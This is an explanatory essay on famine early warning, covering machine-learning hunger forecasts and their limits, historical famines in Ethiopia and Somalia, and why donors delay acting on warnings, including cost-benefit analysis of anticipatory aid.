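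Ravallion draws a similar lesson from 1974. He thinks a believable commitment to import food would almost certainly have lowered expectations of future prices, whereas sending the police after hoarders was probably more useful as publicity than as policy. The Bangladeshi government tried to reassure people, but its stocks that year varied between only about four and ten days' worth of food. Selling from such a small reserve can even raise prices, since traders can see that it will soon run out. A public dashboard of government stocks would have confirmed traders' fears. Forecasts seem most likely to calm a market when the government publishing them also has grain in store or on order.

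### When a border or a checkpoint sets the price

Better information helps least where traders already know that food is expensive but can't bring it in. If an armed group charges 40 coins to let a bag of grain through a checkpoint, traders have no reason to make the trip unless the bag sells for at least 40 coins more on the other side, however good their data. Phones narrowed price gaps in Niger because traders could act on what they learned.

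An export ban has the same effect on a larger scale. Better estimates of world supplies might persuade some governments that they don't need to ban exports. Others might respond to a forecast of a poor harvest by banning exports earlier, before their neighbours could buy. Indian provinces imposed similar bans in 1943, and no forecast could have made them sell to Bengal.

When a currency collapses, food may still be on sale while local money loses its value, as has happened in parts of Yemen. If a currency loses half its value, imported wheat soon costs about twice as much in local money. A public forecast of the fall could hasten it, as people with savings rush to buy dollars or flour. Price estimates would still help an agency that gives out cash. If the price of flour doubles, a payment that bought 50 kilograms will buy only 25. Weekly data would let the agency notice this and raise the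 payment within days, provided its donors agreed to double the budget.

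## Can AI see a famine coming sooner?

The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) about 40 years ago, long before machine learning could help predict famines. Every month, its analysts estimate how many people will need food aid eight months later. An AI forecast is therefore useful if it gives more notice than these analysts do, makes fewer mistakes, or covers places and months that they miss.

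### How to forecast a food crisis

*AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes how FEWS NET's analysts forecast hunger. They start with current conditions in an area, make assumptions about what will happen to people's income and sources of food, and work out what this would mean for households and the area as a whole. Then they consider events, such as a failed rainy season, that could change the forecast. They look at prices, harvests, conflict and demand for seasonal labour together, much as Sen recommended.

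A machine-learning model learns patterns from past crises instead. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest open dataset of its kind, which covers 80 countries between 2007 and 2024. Each row describes one district in one month. Satellites and weather records supply rainfall, temperature, soil moisture and vegetation greenness. The other inputs include food prices, violent events, displaced people, recent disasters, and surveys of what households eat and how they cope with shortages.

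The researchers then choose an outcome to predict, called the label. In this case, the label was whether the district would be in IPC Phase 3 (crisis) or worse three, six or nine months later. A district is in Phase 3 or worse when at least 20 percent of its people urgently need help. FEWS NET grades areas on a compatible scale, so Machefer and colleagues ran their tests with both sets of labels. Other researchers predict food consumption, which surveys measure by asking what a household has eaten recently. *On the forecastability of food insecurity* (Foini, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with data from the World Food Programme (WFP).

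One of the best models in the 2026 study was a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts districts by simple tests, such as whether food prices are far above normal, and each new tree corrects the earlier trees' errors. Together they give a probability of crisis. The researchers tested the model by training it on earlier months, forecasting the next four months and comparing the forecasts with the phases that analysts later assigned. They then added those four months to the training data and repeated the test on the following months.

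The inputs do not include wages or employment. In a slump famine, where prices barely move, the forecasts might therefore give no warning until lost earnings changed what people reported eating in surveys, which could be very late.

### Why last month's map is hard to beat

Hunger usually changes slowly. A family that sold its animals or fled its farm in March will probably still be in trouble in June, so a forecaster who repeats the last known phase will usually be right. But that forecaster can never predict the start of a crisis, which is when a warning is most useful.

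Suppose 1,000 districts are coping today and 40 of them will fall into crisis within three months. The table compares three ways of forecasting which 40. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of crises that the forecast catches. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

| Forecast | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
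|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last phase | 0 | 40 | 0 | 96.0% | no alarms | 0% | 0 |
| Cautious model | 12 | 28 | 4 | 96.8% | 75% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Sensitive model | 28 | 12 | 60 | 92.8% | 32% | 70% | 0.44 |

The sensitive model is the least accurate of the three, but it gives 28 districts time to prepare. Whether it is better than the cautious model depends on how much early aid saves relative to its cost. If early aid costs $1 million a district and saves $7 million wherever a crisis follows, the sensitive model saves $108 million after costs and the cautious one saves $68 million. If early aid saves only $3 million, the sensitive model loses $4 million, while the cautious one still saves $20 million. The two models have nearly the same F1 score regardless of how much early aid saves.

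Real forecasters face similar odds. In a typical test period, only 2 to 5 percent of Machefer and colleagues' observations involved a district falling into crisis or sinking deeper into one. Their best model was TabPFN, a neural network designed for tables of data. This is how it compared with repeating the last phase, for forecasts three months ahead:

| Labels and areas | Measure | Repeat the last phase | Best model |
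|---|---|---|---|
| IPC, all areas | Accuracy | 84% | 87% |
| FEWS NET, all areas | Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| IPC, areas whose status changed at some point | F1 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| FEWS NET, areas whose status changed at some point | F1 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

These are small gains and one small loss. Even the last two rows don't strictly test whether the model can foresee a crisis, because areas whose status changed at some point still kept the same status most of the time. Machefer and colleagues also tried to predict worsening crises directly, and Phase 4 (emergency) or worse, without giving the models the last known phase. They found the results unsatisfactory and concentrated on Phase 3. So their models are good at predicting where there will be crisis-level hunger in three months, but much less reliable at predicting where it will begin or turn into famine.

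The models do have two advantages. The first is that they can rank districts by risk, which helps an agency that can't afford to help them all. The usual measure of this is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of crisis warnings that are correct, across all thresholds for issuing one. Random guessing would score the share of cases that are crises, which was 0.53 in areas whose IPC status changed. The best model scored 0.87 in those areas.

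The models can also forecast hunger in places where nobody has assessed it recently, and where a forecaster therefore can't rely on repeating the last phase. Removing the last known phase lowered the scores of the two models that cope best with missing data by no more than 7 percentage points on any measure.

Scores for single countries are easy to misread. On FEWS NET's labels, the decision-tree model scored a near-perfect 0.995 for Yemen, but 96 percent of the Yemeni observations were crises, so guesswork would have scored 0.96. On the IPC's labels, the model scored only 0.43 for Nigeria, where guesswork would have scored 0.09. The model improved on guesswork far more in Nigeria, but anyone using it there would still have faced many false alarms or missed many crises.

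### From Artemis to HungerMap

Early studies were encouraging. In *A data-driven approach improves food insecurity crisis prediction* (2019), Erin Lentz and colleagues trained a model on data from Malawi for 2010 and 2011, then used it to forecast hunger in 2013. It correctly classified between 83 and 99 percent of the most food-insecure groups of villages, depending on the measure of hunger. In *Predicting Food Crises* (2020), Bo Andrée and colleagues at the World Bank found that statistical forecasts compared well with experts' forecasts, especially when predicting further ahead.

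News reports also offered early signs. Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023), in *Predicting food crises using news streams*, searched 11.2 million articles for mentions of possible causes of food crises. Adding these mentions substantially improved district forecasts in 21 countries up to 12 months ahead, compared with models that used no text.

In September 2018 the World Bank launched the Famine Action Mechanism and announced that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others would develop AI models called Artemis to forecast worsening food crises in real time (World Bank, 2018). *The World Bank is launching a new famine warning system* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) objected that donors already had warning systems and that relief was chronically short of money.

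Artemis became less ambitious. By about 2020 the World Bank's *Famine Action Mechanism (FAM)* page described the modelling as preliminary work to complement existing systems. The partnership had also helped design a World Bank fund for responding early to slow-moving crises. The modelling continued under Zacharey Carmichael, a World Bank economist, whose team tried methods ranging from basic statistics to deep neural networks. In Food Tank's *Seeing the Signs* (2025), Carmichael reported that a model was in use in Somalia and Yemen and could identify past crises with about 80 percent accuracy. He hoped to reach 15 countries by 2026.

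That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the crises were. On the FEWS NET labels in the 2026 study, always predicting a crisis in Yemen would have been right 96 percent of the time. But the World Bank's model is in regular use, unlike many research models. It feeds into the *Joint Monitoring Report*, a World Bank bulletin that national statistical offices now mostly run. *Joint Food Security Monitor* (Lomme and Andrée, 2025) provides the Yemeni data for 335 areas and was updated in May 2026. In Somalia, the same monitoring helped trigger the country's preparedness plan for the first time in February 2026, which released $50 million from the World Bank.

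WFP released its own system, HungerMap Live, in April 2026 (UN News, 2026). It tracks hunger in more than 50 countries and, with support from Google, uses AI to help forecast food needs in 16 of the worst-affected. WFP's announcement includes no accuracy figures, so its forecasts are hard to compare with others.

*CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes an automated system that gives weekly probabilities of crisis, emergency and famine in 43 countries over the next 90 days. Pedersen time-stamps and publishes every forecast so that anyone can compare it with later IPC findings. So far he has tested the system on only four past emergencies. It gave all four its highest warning level, but he says it had already used the data from these tests, and he does not claim that they show how well it will predict.

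None of this adds much to the notice aid agencies already get. Machefer and colleagues' models performed about equally well three, six and nine months ahead, but FEWS NET's analysts already look eight months ahead. More frequent updates may give earlier warning. FEWS NET releases its phase maps at least every four months, so a model that runs monthly could detect a deterioration up to three months before the next map, if its data arrive on time.

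### Wars give less notice than droughts

In a drought, the rain fails months before the food runs out, and satellites can track the withering crops. But a war can start with a decision that only a few people know about. In October 2023, the weight of conflict in Machefer and colleagues' forecasts for Palestine jumped by 79 percent in a month, in response to a war that had already begun in Gaza.

Across all countries, recent violent events were among the least useful inputs for forecasting, but also among the clearest causes of crisis. Machefer and colleagues compared months of unusually heavy violence with other months in the same district, adjusting for weather and other differences. Heavy violence raised the chance of a crisis three months later by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on which of two conflict databases they used. Unusually low rainfall raised it by 1.9 points. These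 effects are modest, and a fairly weak unmeasured cause could explain them. Still, the contrast is plausible, because the models mostly sort districts by lasting differences, such as high food prices, that show where crises usually happen. A sudden battle is a weaker sign of where hunger is common, but it can still push a particular district into crisis.

This is a serious weakness, since war has accompanied every recent great famine. But the country scores don't prove that hunger is harder to forecast in wartime, because the ranking depends on whose labels are used. On FEWS NET's labels, the model scored 0.81 in Kenya, where drought often causes hunger, and only 0.55 in war-torn Sudan. On the IPC's labels, it scored higher in Sudan (0.77) than in Kenya (0.64), partly because crises were more common in Sudan.

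Language models could add information that these tables lack, such as the history of a militia or the terms of a ceasefire, but their coverage is uneven. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) examines gaps in that coverage across different conflict zones. Models that learn from news also have the least information about places where journalists can't work, which are often the places where people are cut off from food.

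Other shocks have no precedent in the data. Dave English, an engineer at FEWS NET, asks how a global model would have handled the war in Ukraine, when major exporters of wheat and fertiliser stopped selling and prices soared. A model trained only on past crises would probably have done badly. A capable language model might do better, because it could work out which countries bought Ukrainian wheat and how losing it would affect their bread prices, as a good analyst would.

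### Models that learn from cautious committees

The IPC phases used as labels are judgements. Committees of analysts look at prices, weather, diets and other evidence, and agree on how many people in each area urgently need help. Many people who use the findings suspect the committees of exaggerating, and in 2021 the IPC asked Lentz and her colleagues to check whether they do.

UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* reports that researchers found the opposite. They examined nearly 10,000 assessments of 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, covering 917 million people. The assessments bunched just below the 20 percent threshold for Phase 3, whereas even-handed committees should have placed about as many areas just above it as just below. The bunching was worse where the evidence conflicted, which suggests that committees lean towards the lower figure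 when they are unsure.

The researchers estimated from the same evidence that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's 226.9 million. If they are right, the committees missed more than one in five of the people in urgent need. The higher figure could be wrong too, since the evidence is messy and committees may have local knowledge that no indicator records. But it is hard to think of a reason why the share of people in urgent need would so often be 19 percent.

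This caution can distort a model that is trained and scored on the committees' classifications. Suppose the evidence shows that 22 percent of people in a district urgently need help, but the committee settles on 19 percent and puts the district in Phase 2. A model that correctly forecasts a crisis is scored as raising a false alarm, while one that matches the committee's lower estimate scores better. A developer could spend years improving a model's score and end up with one that reproduces the committees' mistakes.

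Successful aid creates a similar problem. If a warning brings food in time and the district never reaches Phase 3, the warning will look like a false alarm in the data. Hope Michelson, one of Lentz's co-authors, says that if the assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong." A model trained on enough of these cases may learn that drought is harmless in places where aid usually arrives, and then badly underestimate the danger in a year when aid doesn't come.

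More capable AI could help by applying the IPC's rules consistently and by showing a committee where its figure conflicts with the evidence. It would still need to learn from something better than the committee's judgement, such as measurements of malnutrition and deaths. Even good surveys can disagree. Food Security Portal's *Measuring the state of global food insecurity* (2026) notes that different measures can identify different countries as the most vulnerable.

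### The surveys are disappearing

FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid. Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen* reported that Chemonics, the contractor that ran it, was waiting for at least $100 million in US government payments and laid off more than 60 percent of its US staff. The IPC didn't depend on the same money, but many of the charities that collected its data did. Alex de Waal told Michigan Public (2025) that FEWS NET had been faster and more rigorous than the UN-backed system.

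Mersie (2025) reported in *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* that the system had returned in June 2025. FEWS NET promised to restore full coverage over the following months, but it stopped reporting on Gaza that autumn. In the summer of 2026 it also paused its reports on Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). The United States had cut aid to all three countries. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former American aid official, thought the government did not want its own analysts to document the damage from the cuts. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy. On 31 August it announced that reports on the three countries would resume in September.

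The losses go well beyond one network. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) found that 18 of the 65 countries and territories chosen for the year's main report on food crises had no usable data on acute hunger, the worst coverage in a decade. WFP interviewed 800,000 households in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before. In West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries could collect new survey data for the March 2026 assessments.

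In 2025 some researchers proposed using AI to substitute for the missing data, according to Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in*. AI can do this for a while, since the models that still worked without the last known phase show that weather, price and conflict records carry a good deal of information. But those models were trained on years of earlier assessments, and the researchers needed later ones to check their accuracy. Assessments were already sparse before the cuts. The 2026 study's dataset lacked IPC phases for 87 percent of district-months and FEWS NET phases for 81 percent.

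A model that runs for several years without new surveys can also become inaccurate without anyone noticing. If half the farmers in a district leave for the city, a poor harvest will no longer affect the district as it did when the model was trained. World Bank economists write that "no amount of algorithmic sophistication" can settle whether conditions are changing if the basic information is missing.

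### What would more capable AI add?

AI is most likely to help by reading large amounts of text. FEWS NET already uses language models to pick out causes and effects from thousands of old reports, such as how a border closure affected the price of maize. It wants to build this into a system that helps field analysts reason about the future. A stronger model could also read local radio transcripts, market reports and aid workers' messages in dozens of languages, which would be especially useful for countries that FEWS NET has stopped covering.

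Advanced AI might also catch mistakes that simpler systems make. FEWS NET once tried to count East African cattle from satellite images and found almost none, because the satellite passed at noon, when the animals were standing under trees. A capable model could recognise this and warn the analysts, though it still couldn't count the hidden cattle.

Proving that a language model can forecast famine will take time. A model trained on text from 2026 may appear to predict the famines of 2024 and 2025 when it is only reproducing reports of them from its training data. The fair test is a public record of forecasts made in advance, like the one Pedersen has started. Because few places enter famine in any year, even a good forecaster will need several years, or a broader target such as Phase 4, to show that its success isn't luck.

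Cheaper surveys could be AI's largest contribution. Software that interviews people by phone in their own language could reach many more households for the same money. It would miss people without phones and towns where the network is down. Measuring a child's arm for signs of malnutrition also requires someone on site, and in a siege the people in control can keep surveyors out. They can also keep their plans secret, so no forecaster can fully predict what they will do next.

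For now, better data would probably improve forecasts more than better models would. Replacing decision trees with a newer neural network raised accuracy on the IPC's labels from 85 to 87 percent. More than a quarter of the countries of most concern had no usable hunger data.

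## Why do famine warnings go unheeded?

Ethiopia has had at least four major food crises since 1970, and each time someone gave warning while there was still time to save many lives. Three became famines. In the fourth, in 2015 and 2016, an extreme drought left millions needing aid, but there was no famine.

### Wollo, 1972–74

In 1972 the main rains failed in Wollo, a north-eastern Ethiopian province of about 2.5 million people. An agriculture ministry official estimated the grain harvest there at 120,000 tonnes, less than a sixth of the usual 750,000. But *The Ethiopian famine* (Miller and Holt, 1975) cites a government survey in which 79 percent of districts nationwide reported an average crop or better.

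Sen argued that people in Wollo starved because they had no money to bring in food from elsewhere. Most of the destitute came from farming families, who depended on their crop for both food and income. These families dismissed servants and stopped buying cloth and other goods, so labourers and weavers went hungry too. The Afar, who herd animals in the eastern lowlands, had recently lost some of their best dry-season grazing to cotton and sugar plantations. Grain prices in Dessie, the provincial capital, barely rose because hungry people had so little to spend, which is why food prices alone do not reveal a slump famine like this one.

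Devereux objected in *Entitlements, Availability and Famine* (1988) that food was short as well. He thought the poorest victims starved because they had lost their incomes, while better-off families could still pay but couldn't find enough to buy. Gopu Kumar's *Ethiopian Famines 1973-1985* keeps Sen's framework but attributes both this famine and the next one mainly to falls in food supply. Devereux and Kumar are surely right that food was short within Wollo. Dessie is also on a main road, so its prices are a poor guide to grain prices in a village several days' walk away.

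But there was food elsewhere in Ethiopia, and buying it would not have cost much. Miller and Holt calculated that 100,000 tonnes would have given a million people half a kilogram of grain a day for 200 days. They put the cost at about £5 a person, or £5 million in total, which was roughly a sixth of the government's annual revenue.

Ethiopia's agriculture ministry warned the government in November 1972 to expect severe shortages. In March 1973 about 1,500 peasants from Wollo marched to Addis Ababa to beg for help. The government did not ask international agencies for aid until April. *The Politics of Starvation* (1975), by the journalist Jack Shepherd, describes how Emperor Haile Selassie's officials denied the famine and discouraged publicity, and how UN agencies that knew about it kept quiet to avoid offending them.

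Miller and Holt blame the government less, because they attribute much of the delay to the time it takes to find, ship and distribute grain. That wait is a good reason to ask for grain early. The first foreign grain reached port as the next harvest was starting. If the government had asked in November, the same wait would have brought the grain in around the middle of 1973, before the crisis peaked in August. The government distributed 6,500 tonnes in Wollo that year, enough for about 65,000 people, but 284,000 were receiving some kind of help in August alone. Miller and Holt estimate that between 40,000 and 80,000 people died.

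With today's satellites and crop models, anyone abroad could have seen Ethiopia's failed harvest by the end of 1972. The government would have learned little, since its own ministry had already told it most of this, but it would have found the famine much harder to hide. Television eventually exposed the famine. Students spliced pictures of starving peasants with film of the emperor's lavish 80th birthday party, and soldiers overthrew him in 1974. Alex de Waal writes in the World Peace Foundation's *Ethiopia* that the new military government learned "that the story of hunger was the problem, not the hunger itself."

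### The famine that began before the drought

The next famine killed at least 400,000 people in northern Ethiopia between 1983 and 1985. Human Rights Watch's *Counter-Insurgency and Famine in Tigray and Its Borderlands, 1980-84*, also by de Waal, argues that the famine began before the drought that is usually blamed for it. The table shows rainfall at Kobo, in northern Wollo, close to the centre of the famine.

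| Year | Main-season rain at Kobo | Ethiopia's food output per head (1974–76 = 100) | Grain price in east Tigray, Nov–Dec (birr per 100 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 646 mm | 102 | 100 |
| 1982 | 362 mm | 110 | 165 |
| 1983 | 150 mm | 99 | 225 |
| 1984 | 51 mm | 90 | 300 |

In 1982 Ethiopia had one of its best harvests on record, yet grain in east Tigray cost 65 percent more than a year earlier. Human Rights Watch attributes the price rise to the government's war against the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), a rebel movement that most of the rural population supported.

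The Ethiopian air force bombed rural markets, so traders met at night or gave up. Soldiers at roadblocks stopped grain from moving, and traders who avoided the roads had to use pack animals, which cost three to ten times as much. In 1982 sorghum sold for 45 birr per 100 kilograms in the rebel-held town of Sheraro and 130 to 160 birr in a government-held town nearby. Tembien, a hungry district of Tigray, probably suffered worse than anywhere else in the country. In late 1983 farmers from the Simien mountains were selling 300 to 400 tonnes of grain a week there, until the army blocked the route. Human Rights Watch thinks that at least 10,000 tonnes would have come that way during the dry season. On Miller and Holt's ration of half a kilogram a day, that would have fed 100,000 people for 200 days.

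Early in 1983 the army also attacked Shire, in western Tigray, which normally grew more food than it needed. Troops burned fields and grain stores and drove out more than 100,000 farmers. Hundreds of thousands of people from poorer districts had gone to western Tigray for work, and many had to leave. Destitute migrants soon crowded into relief camps further south, and on 16 February British aid agencies appealed for help. Human Rights Watch says the offensive caused the influx. The full assault began only on the day of the appeal, but the army had been raiding the area since January, which could explain why migrants arrived earlier.

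Other scholars give nature a larger role. *The development of the 1983-85 famine in northern Ethiopia* (Cutler, 1988) lists failed rains and pests alongside warfare. Human Rights Watch complains that Kumar had to infer a collapse in food output from the famine itself, because the official figures do not show one. But those figures are national, and nobody has reliable ones for Tigray, so they can't rule out a severe local shortage. The 1984 drought cut Wollo's harvest to 28 percent of the previous year's. Human Rights Watch itself attributes only "something over half" of the deaths to human rights abuses, which would still mean that war policy killed at least 200,000 people.

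Aid agencies and Ethiopia's own relief commission repeatedly warned foreign governments of disaster in 1983 and 1984. Other parts of the Ethiopian government suppressed the news from April to September 1984, while the government prepared to celebrate ten years in power. Donors argued that the ports couldn't handle more grain, that the figures were invented, or that the government couldn't be trusted with aid. Ethiopia was also a Soviet ally. MERIP's *Ethiopia and the Politics of Famine Relief* (1987) reports that the American task force on the famine included the Defense Department and the CIA, which suggests that strategic interests influenced decisions about aid.

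On 23 October 1984 the BBC showed film of starving people at Korem. A month later, British members of parliament asked Hugh Mackay of Save the Children why nobody had told them. He replied that his charity had told the embassy, but "people will not believe a famine until they see it." US government aid to Ethiopia rose from $11 million in financial year 1983 to $23 million in 1984 and $350 million in 1985, according to Human Rights Watch.

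The aid saved many lives, but in 1985 about 90 percent of it went to the government and agencies working on its side, which could reach only a minority of the hungry. Human Rights Watch reports that the government withheld aid from Tigray and tried to stop it from reaching rebel areas.

An AI system relying on weather and harvests would probably have missed the start of this famine, because satellite images suggest that the spring crop of 1983 was normal. The earliest warning came from people following the war. In November 1980 the newsletter *Africa Confidential* wrote that "a consequence of the fighting is likely to be widespread famine." A language model given refugees' accounts, market prices and reports of bombing might have made the same prediction and shown donors which side could reach the hungry. Donors would still have had to believe the warning, and then deal with a government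 that was helping to cause the famine.

### The drought of 2015 and 2016

In 2015 El Niño caused a drought in Ethiopia so severe that donors later judged it probably a once-in-several-centuries event. About 10 million people needed emergency food aid, in addition to the roughly 8 million the state already supported. De Waal says the government promptly released $300 million for food imports and pledged another $700 million. It never had to spend the $700 million, because donors trusted its plans and paid the rest.

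The government could also reach people through its Productive Safety Net Programme, which since 2005 had given poor rural families food or cash for about six months a year, mostly in return for work such as building terraces and roads. Donors paid for most of it. When the drought came, officials already had lists of poor families and a system for paying them, and the emergency operation could work alongside the programme. A family that expected a payment also had less reason to sell its ox. In Sen's terms, the programme added a transfer to the family's entitlement before the harvest failed.

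The safety net was only part of the reason the response worked. Ethiopia was also richer than in 1984 and had better roads, and there was no war in the north. The governing coalition was not democratic, but it had strong reasons to prevent another famine, having grown out of the TPLF, whose leaders had lived through the earlier one. AI could have usefully improved a response that already worked by identifying the worst-hit districts sooner and updating the lists of people who needed help.

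### Tigray under siege

In November 2020 war broke out between the federal government and the TPLF, which had lost national power but still ran Tigray. Soldiers looted food and destroyed crops and tools. On 6 April 2021 the World Peace Foundation's *Starving Tigray* (2021) warned of famine. In June an IPC analysis found about 350,000 people in Phase 5. The federal government rejected the finding and blocked further IPC analyses.

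Tigrayan forces recaptured the regional capital, Mekelle, at the end of that month. The federal government then cut off electricity, phones, banking and fuel, and let in only a small part of the aid that the UN said Tigray needed. The government expelled seven senior UN officials in September. No food convoy reached Tigray by road between mid-December 2021 and the start of April 2022. Teachers and nurses couldn't withdraw their savings, so some had to beg.

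WFP did manage a survey, and reported in January 2022 that almost 40 percent of Tigrayans had an extreme lack of food. But a famine classification also needs evidence on malnutrition and deaths, which the siege made very hard to collect. Researchers at Ghent University later estimated that hundreds of thousands of civilians had died from hunger, violence and lack of medical care, though such estimates are disputed and very uncertain. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in Tigray* (2025) describes how the outside world has almost forgotten the disaster and has sent little aid since.

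AI could have estimated hunger from satellite images, interviews with refugees in Sudan and earlier surveys, although the phone blackout would have limited its data. A credible monthly estimate of deaths might have made the siege harder for Ethiopia's foreign partners to ignore. But the main facts were public by mid-2021, and the government was blocking the aid lorries, which could not enter without its permission.

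### Three droughts in Somalia

Somalia is a better place to study whether warnings lead to action, because forecasters issued warnings before three droughts that had very different outcomes.

From the second half of 2010, FEWS NET and a UN food security unit warned repeatedly that drought would bring severe hunger to southern Somalia. Donors increased their aid substantially only after the UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson (2013) estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, including around 133,000 children under five. Roughly half of the 258,000 had died before the declaration.

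The delay had political causes. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled most of the famine area and had barred WFP and other agencies. Charities also feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if any of their aid reached the group, and the United States relaxed its rules only in August 2011. The London think tank ODI cites the Somali famine when it argues that mass deaths usually occur because a warring party keeps people from aid. That explains part of the delay, but donors had also put up a legal barrier that they could have removed months earlier.

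When FEWS NET warned of another possible famine in January 2017, donors gave large sums within months. Al-Shabaab still held much of the countryside, but agencies sent cash to people's mobile phones and expanded services in towns that the hungry could reach. No famine followed. In 2022, after several failed rainy seasons in a row, the IPC projected famine in two districts. Donors again increased aid, much of it American, before any area had crossed the famine thresholds, and none did.

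Even so, later studies estimated about 45,000 extra deaths over 2017 and 2018 and 43,000 in 2022, each about a sixth of the toll in 2010–12. Earlier aid can't explain the whole difference, because the droughts, food prices and access also differed. But none of the three responses required a breakthrough in forecasting. In 2017 donors remembered 2011, and many of the officials involved did not want to repeat it.

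The latest warning is harder to interpret. In September 2026 the IPC warned that floods could bring famine to displaced people in Baidoa, Somalia. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's release *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) reports that by 27 November the risk of famine had receded and nobody in Somalia was projected to be in Phase 5. Aid may have averted the danger, or the floods may have been milder than expected, and a donor would find it hard to tell which.

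### Why officials wait for certainty

Rob Bailey of the think tank Chatham House concluded in *Managing Famine Risk* (2013) that governments get little political reward for preventing a famine but take real risks by acting early. Money might reach an enemy, for example, or prop up a hostile government. An official who pays for relief may also have to explain the waste if no famine follows. If the official waits and a famine comes, most other donors will have waited too, and the official can blame a drought or a warlord. Each donor also has a reason to hope that another will pay first.

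Donors have good reasons to doubt some warnings. Human Rights Watch notes that the Ethiopian relief commission's crop estimates in the early 1980s were always pessimistic, because its job was to find shortages and appeal for aid. In 1984 the commission also greatly exaggerated how much northern Ethiopia depended on the spring harvest.

Suppose a crisis occurs one year in ten, and an agency raises the alarm in every crisis year and in half of the others. Over a century it raises 55 alarms, of which 10 are right, so an alarm is followed by a crisis 18 percent of the time. An independent forecaster that catches nine crises in ten and raises a false alarm in a tenth of the other years would raise 18 alarms, of which 9 would be right, or 50 percent. AI could help a good deal here if donors trusted it more than they trust an agency that is asking them for money.

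Even independent experts can be wrong. In January 2024 de Waal wrote for the World Peace Foundation that famine in Ethiopia could kill as many as a million people that year. FEWS NET had predicted a sharp rise in emergency-level hunger, and food aid was just restarting after the American government and WFP had suspended it for months because officials and soldiers were stealing it on a huge scale. Some people starved in 2024, but far fewer than a million died. The warning was reasonable given what de Waal knew, but a sceptical finance minister may remember only that the number was far too high.

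### Paying before the disaster

In anticipatory action, forecasters, the government and aid agencies agree before a crisis on what will trigger aid, such as a forecast that a river will rise above a certain level. They also agree who will get help and what it will cost. A fund promises to release the money as soon as a forecast reaches the trigger, so nobody has to persuade donors during the crisis. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund and the Red Cross's disaster fund both hold money for this purpose.

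The choice of trigger depends on the cost of a false alarm. Let p be the chance of a crisis, F the cost of acting when no crisis comes, and B the benefit of having acted early when one does. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + B).

In a hypothetical district, early aid costs $20 million. If a crisis follows, the agency spends another $15 million, for a total of $35 million, compared with $60 million if it had waited. Acting early therefore saves the agency $25 million if there is a crisis and wastes $20 million if there is not. In a crisis, families would lose $100 million in animals, earnings and health if aid came late, but $20 million if it came early.

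| What the decision-maker counts | F | B | Act if the chance of crisis is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's budget | $20m | $25m | 44% |
| The budget and families' losses | $20m | $105m | 16% |
| The same, with half of any unneeded aid still doing some good | $10m | $105m | 9% |
| The budget and $50m worth of blame for a false alarm | $70m | $25m | 74% |

If families' losses count, even the agency that often raises false alarms is worth heeding, since its warnings mean an 18 percent chance of crisis. The official who fears blame would ignore the independent forecaster's warning, even at a 50 percent chance. A better forecast could eventually persuade that official, but a rule agreed in advance might do so more easily, because nobody can blame an official for following it. These figures leave out deaths, and counting them would justify acting at a much lower chance of crisis.

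WFP claims that each dollar spent on anticipatory action can prevent up to $7 of losses (Khorsandi, *WFP Global Outlook*, 2025). If a dollar saves $7 when the disaster comes and nothing when it doesn't, acting early saves money on average if the chance of disaster is above one in seven. But $7 is at the top of the range. FAO's case studies found a return of about $7 for herders facing a harsh winter in Mongolia, $3.50 for herders in Kenya and $2.50 for farmers in Madagascar. At $2.50, the chance of disaster would have to be above 40 percent.

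The best-known study of the results comes from Bangladesh. In July 2020, a forecast ten days ahead showed a high chance of severe flooding on the Jamuna river, and agencies began to prepare. A second forecast, five days ahead, triggered the payments. WFP sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of 23,434 households, mostly before the flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople et al., 2021) compared recipients with similar households that got no payment. Recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets.

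These are large effects for $53. But the researchers didn't assign the payments at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also compared early cash with no cash, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from paying early. A newer randomised trial by the International Rescue Committee in north-eastern Nigeria gave some farming families cash before seasonal floods and others cash afterwards. Those who got it early took more precautions and relied less on harmful ways of coping, such as selling things they needed. Paying early therefore seems to help, but few trials have measured the effect of timing directly.

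Most of this evidence concerns floods and droughts, which forecasters can measure and nobody can hide. FAO and WFP now plan to protect 9 million people in 22 countries from El Niño in this way. AI forecasts should help by reducing false alarms and covering rivers and districts that have no gauges.

A rule for triggering aid is much harder to write for war. A trigger based on the number of battles might send aid to the wrong places, and if the trigger were an official hunger figure, a government could suppress it, as Ethiopia's did in 2021. An army can also block the roads after the money arrives. ODI calls it a "dangerous fallacy" to think that a few anticipatory projects could prevent famines, which is right about sieges but too strong as a general rule. In Somalia in 2017, early money prevented many deaths during a war because enough people could still reach a town or receive cash by phone.

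### The money is running out

A trigger cannot release aid if its fund is empty. Food and nutrition aid to the five gravest crises, in Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Nigeria and Yemen, fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025, a drop that FAO puts at 62 percent. The need had not fallen, and all five countries have repeatedly been on the agencies' list of gravest concerns since 2022.

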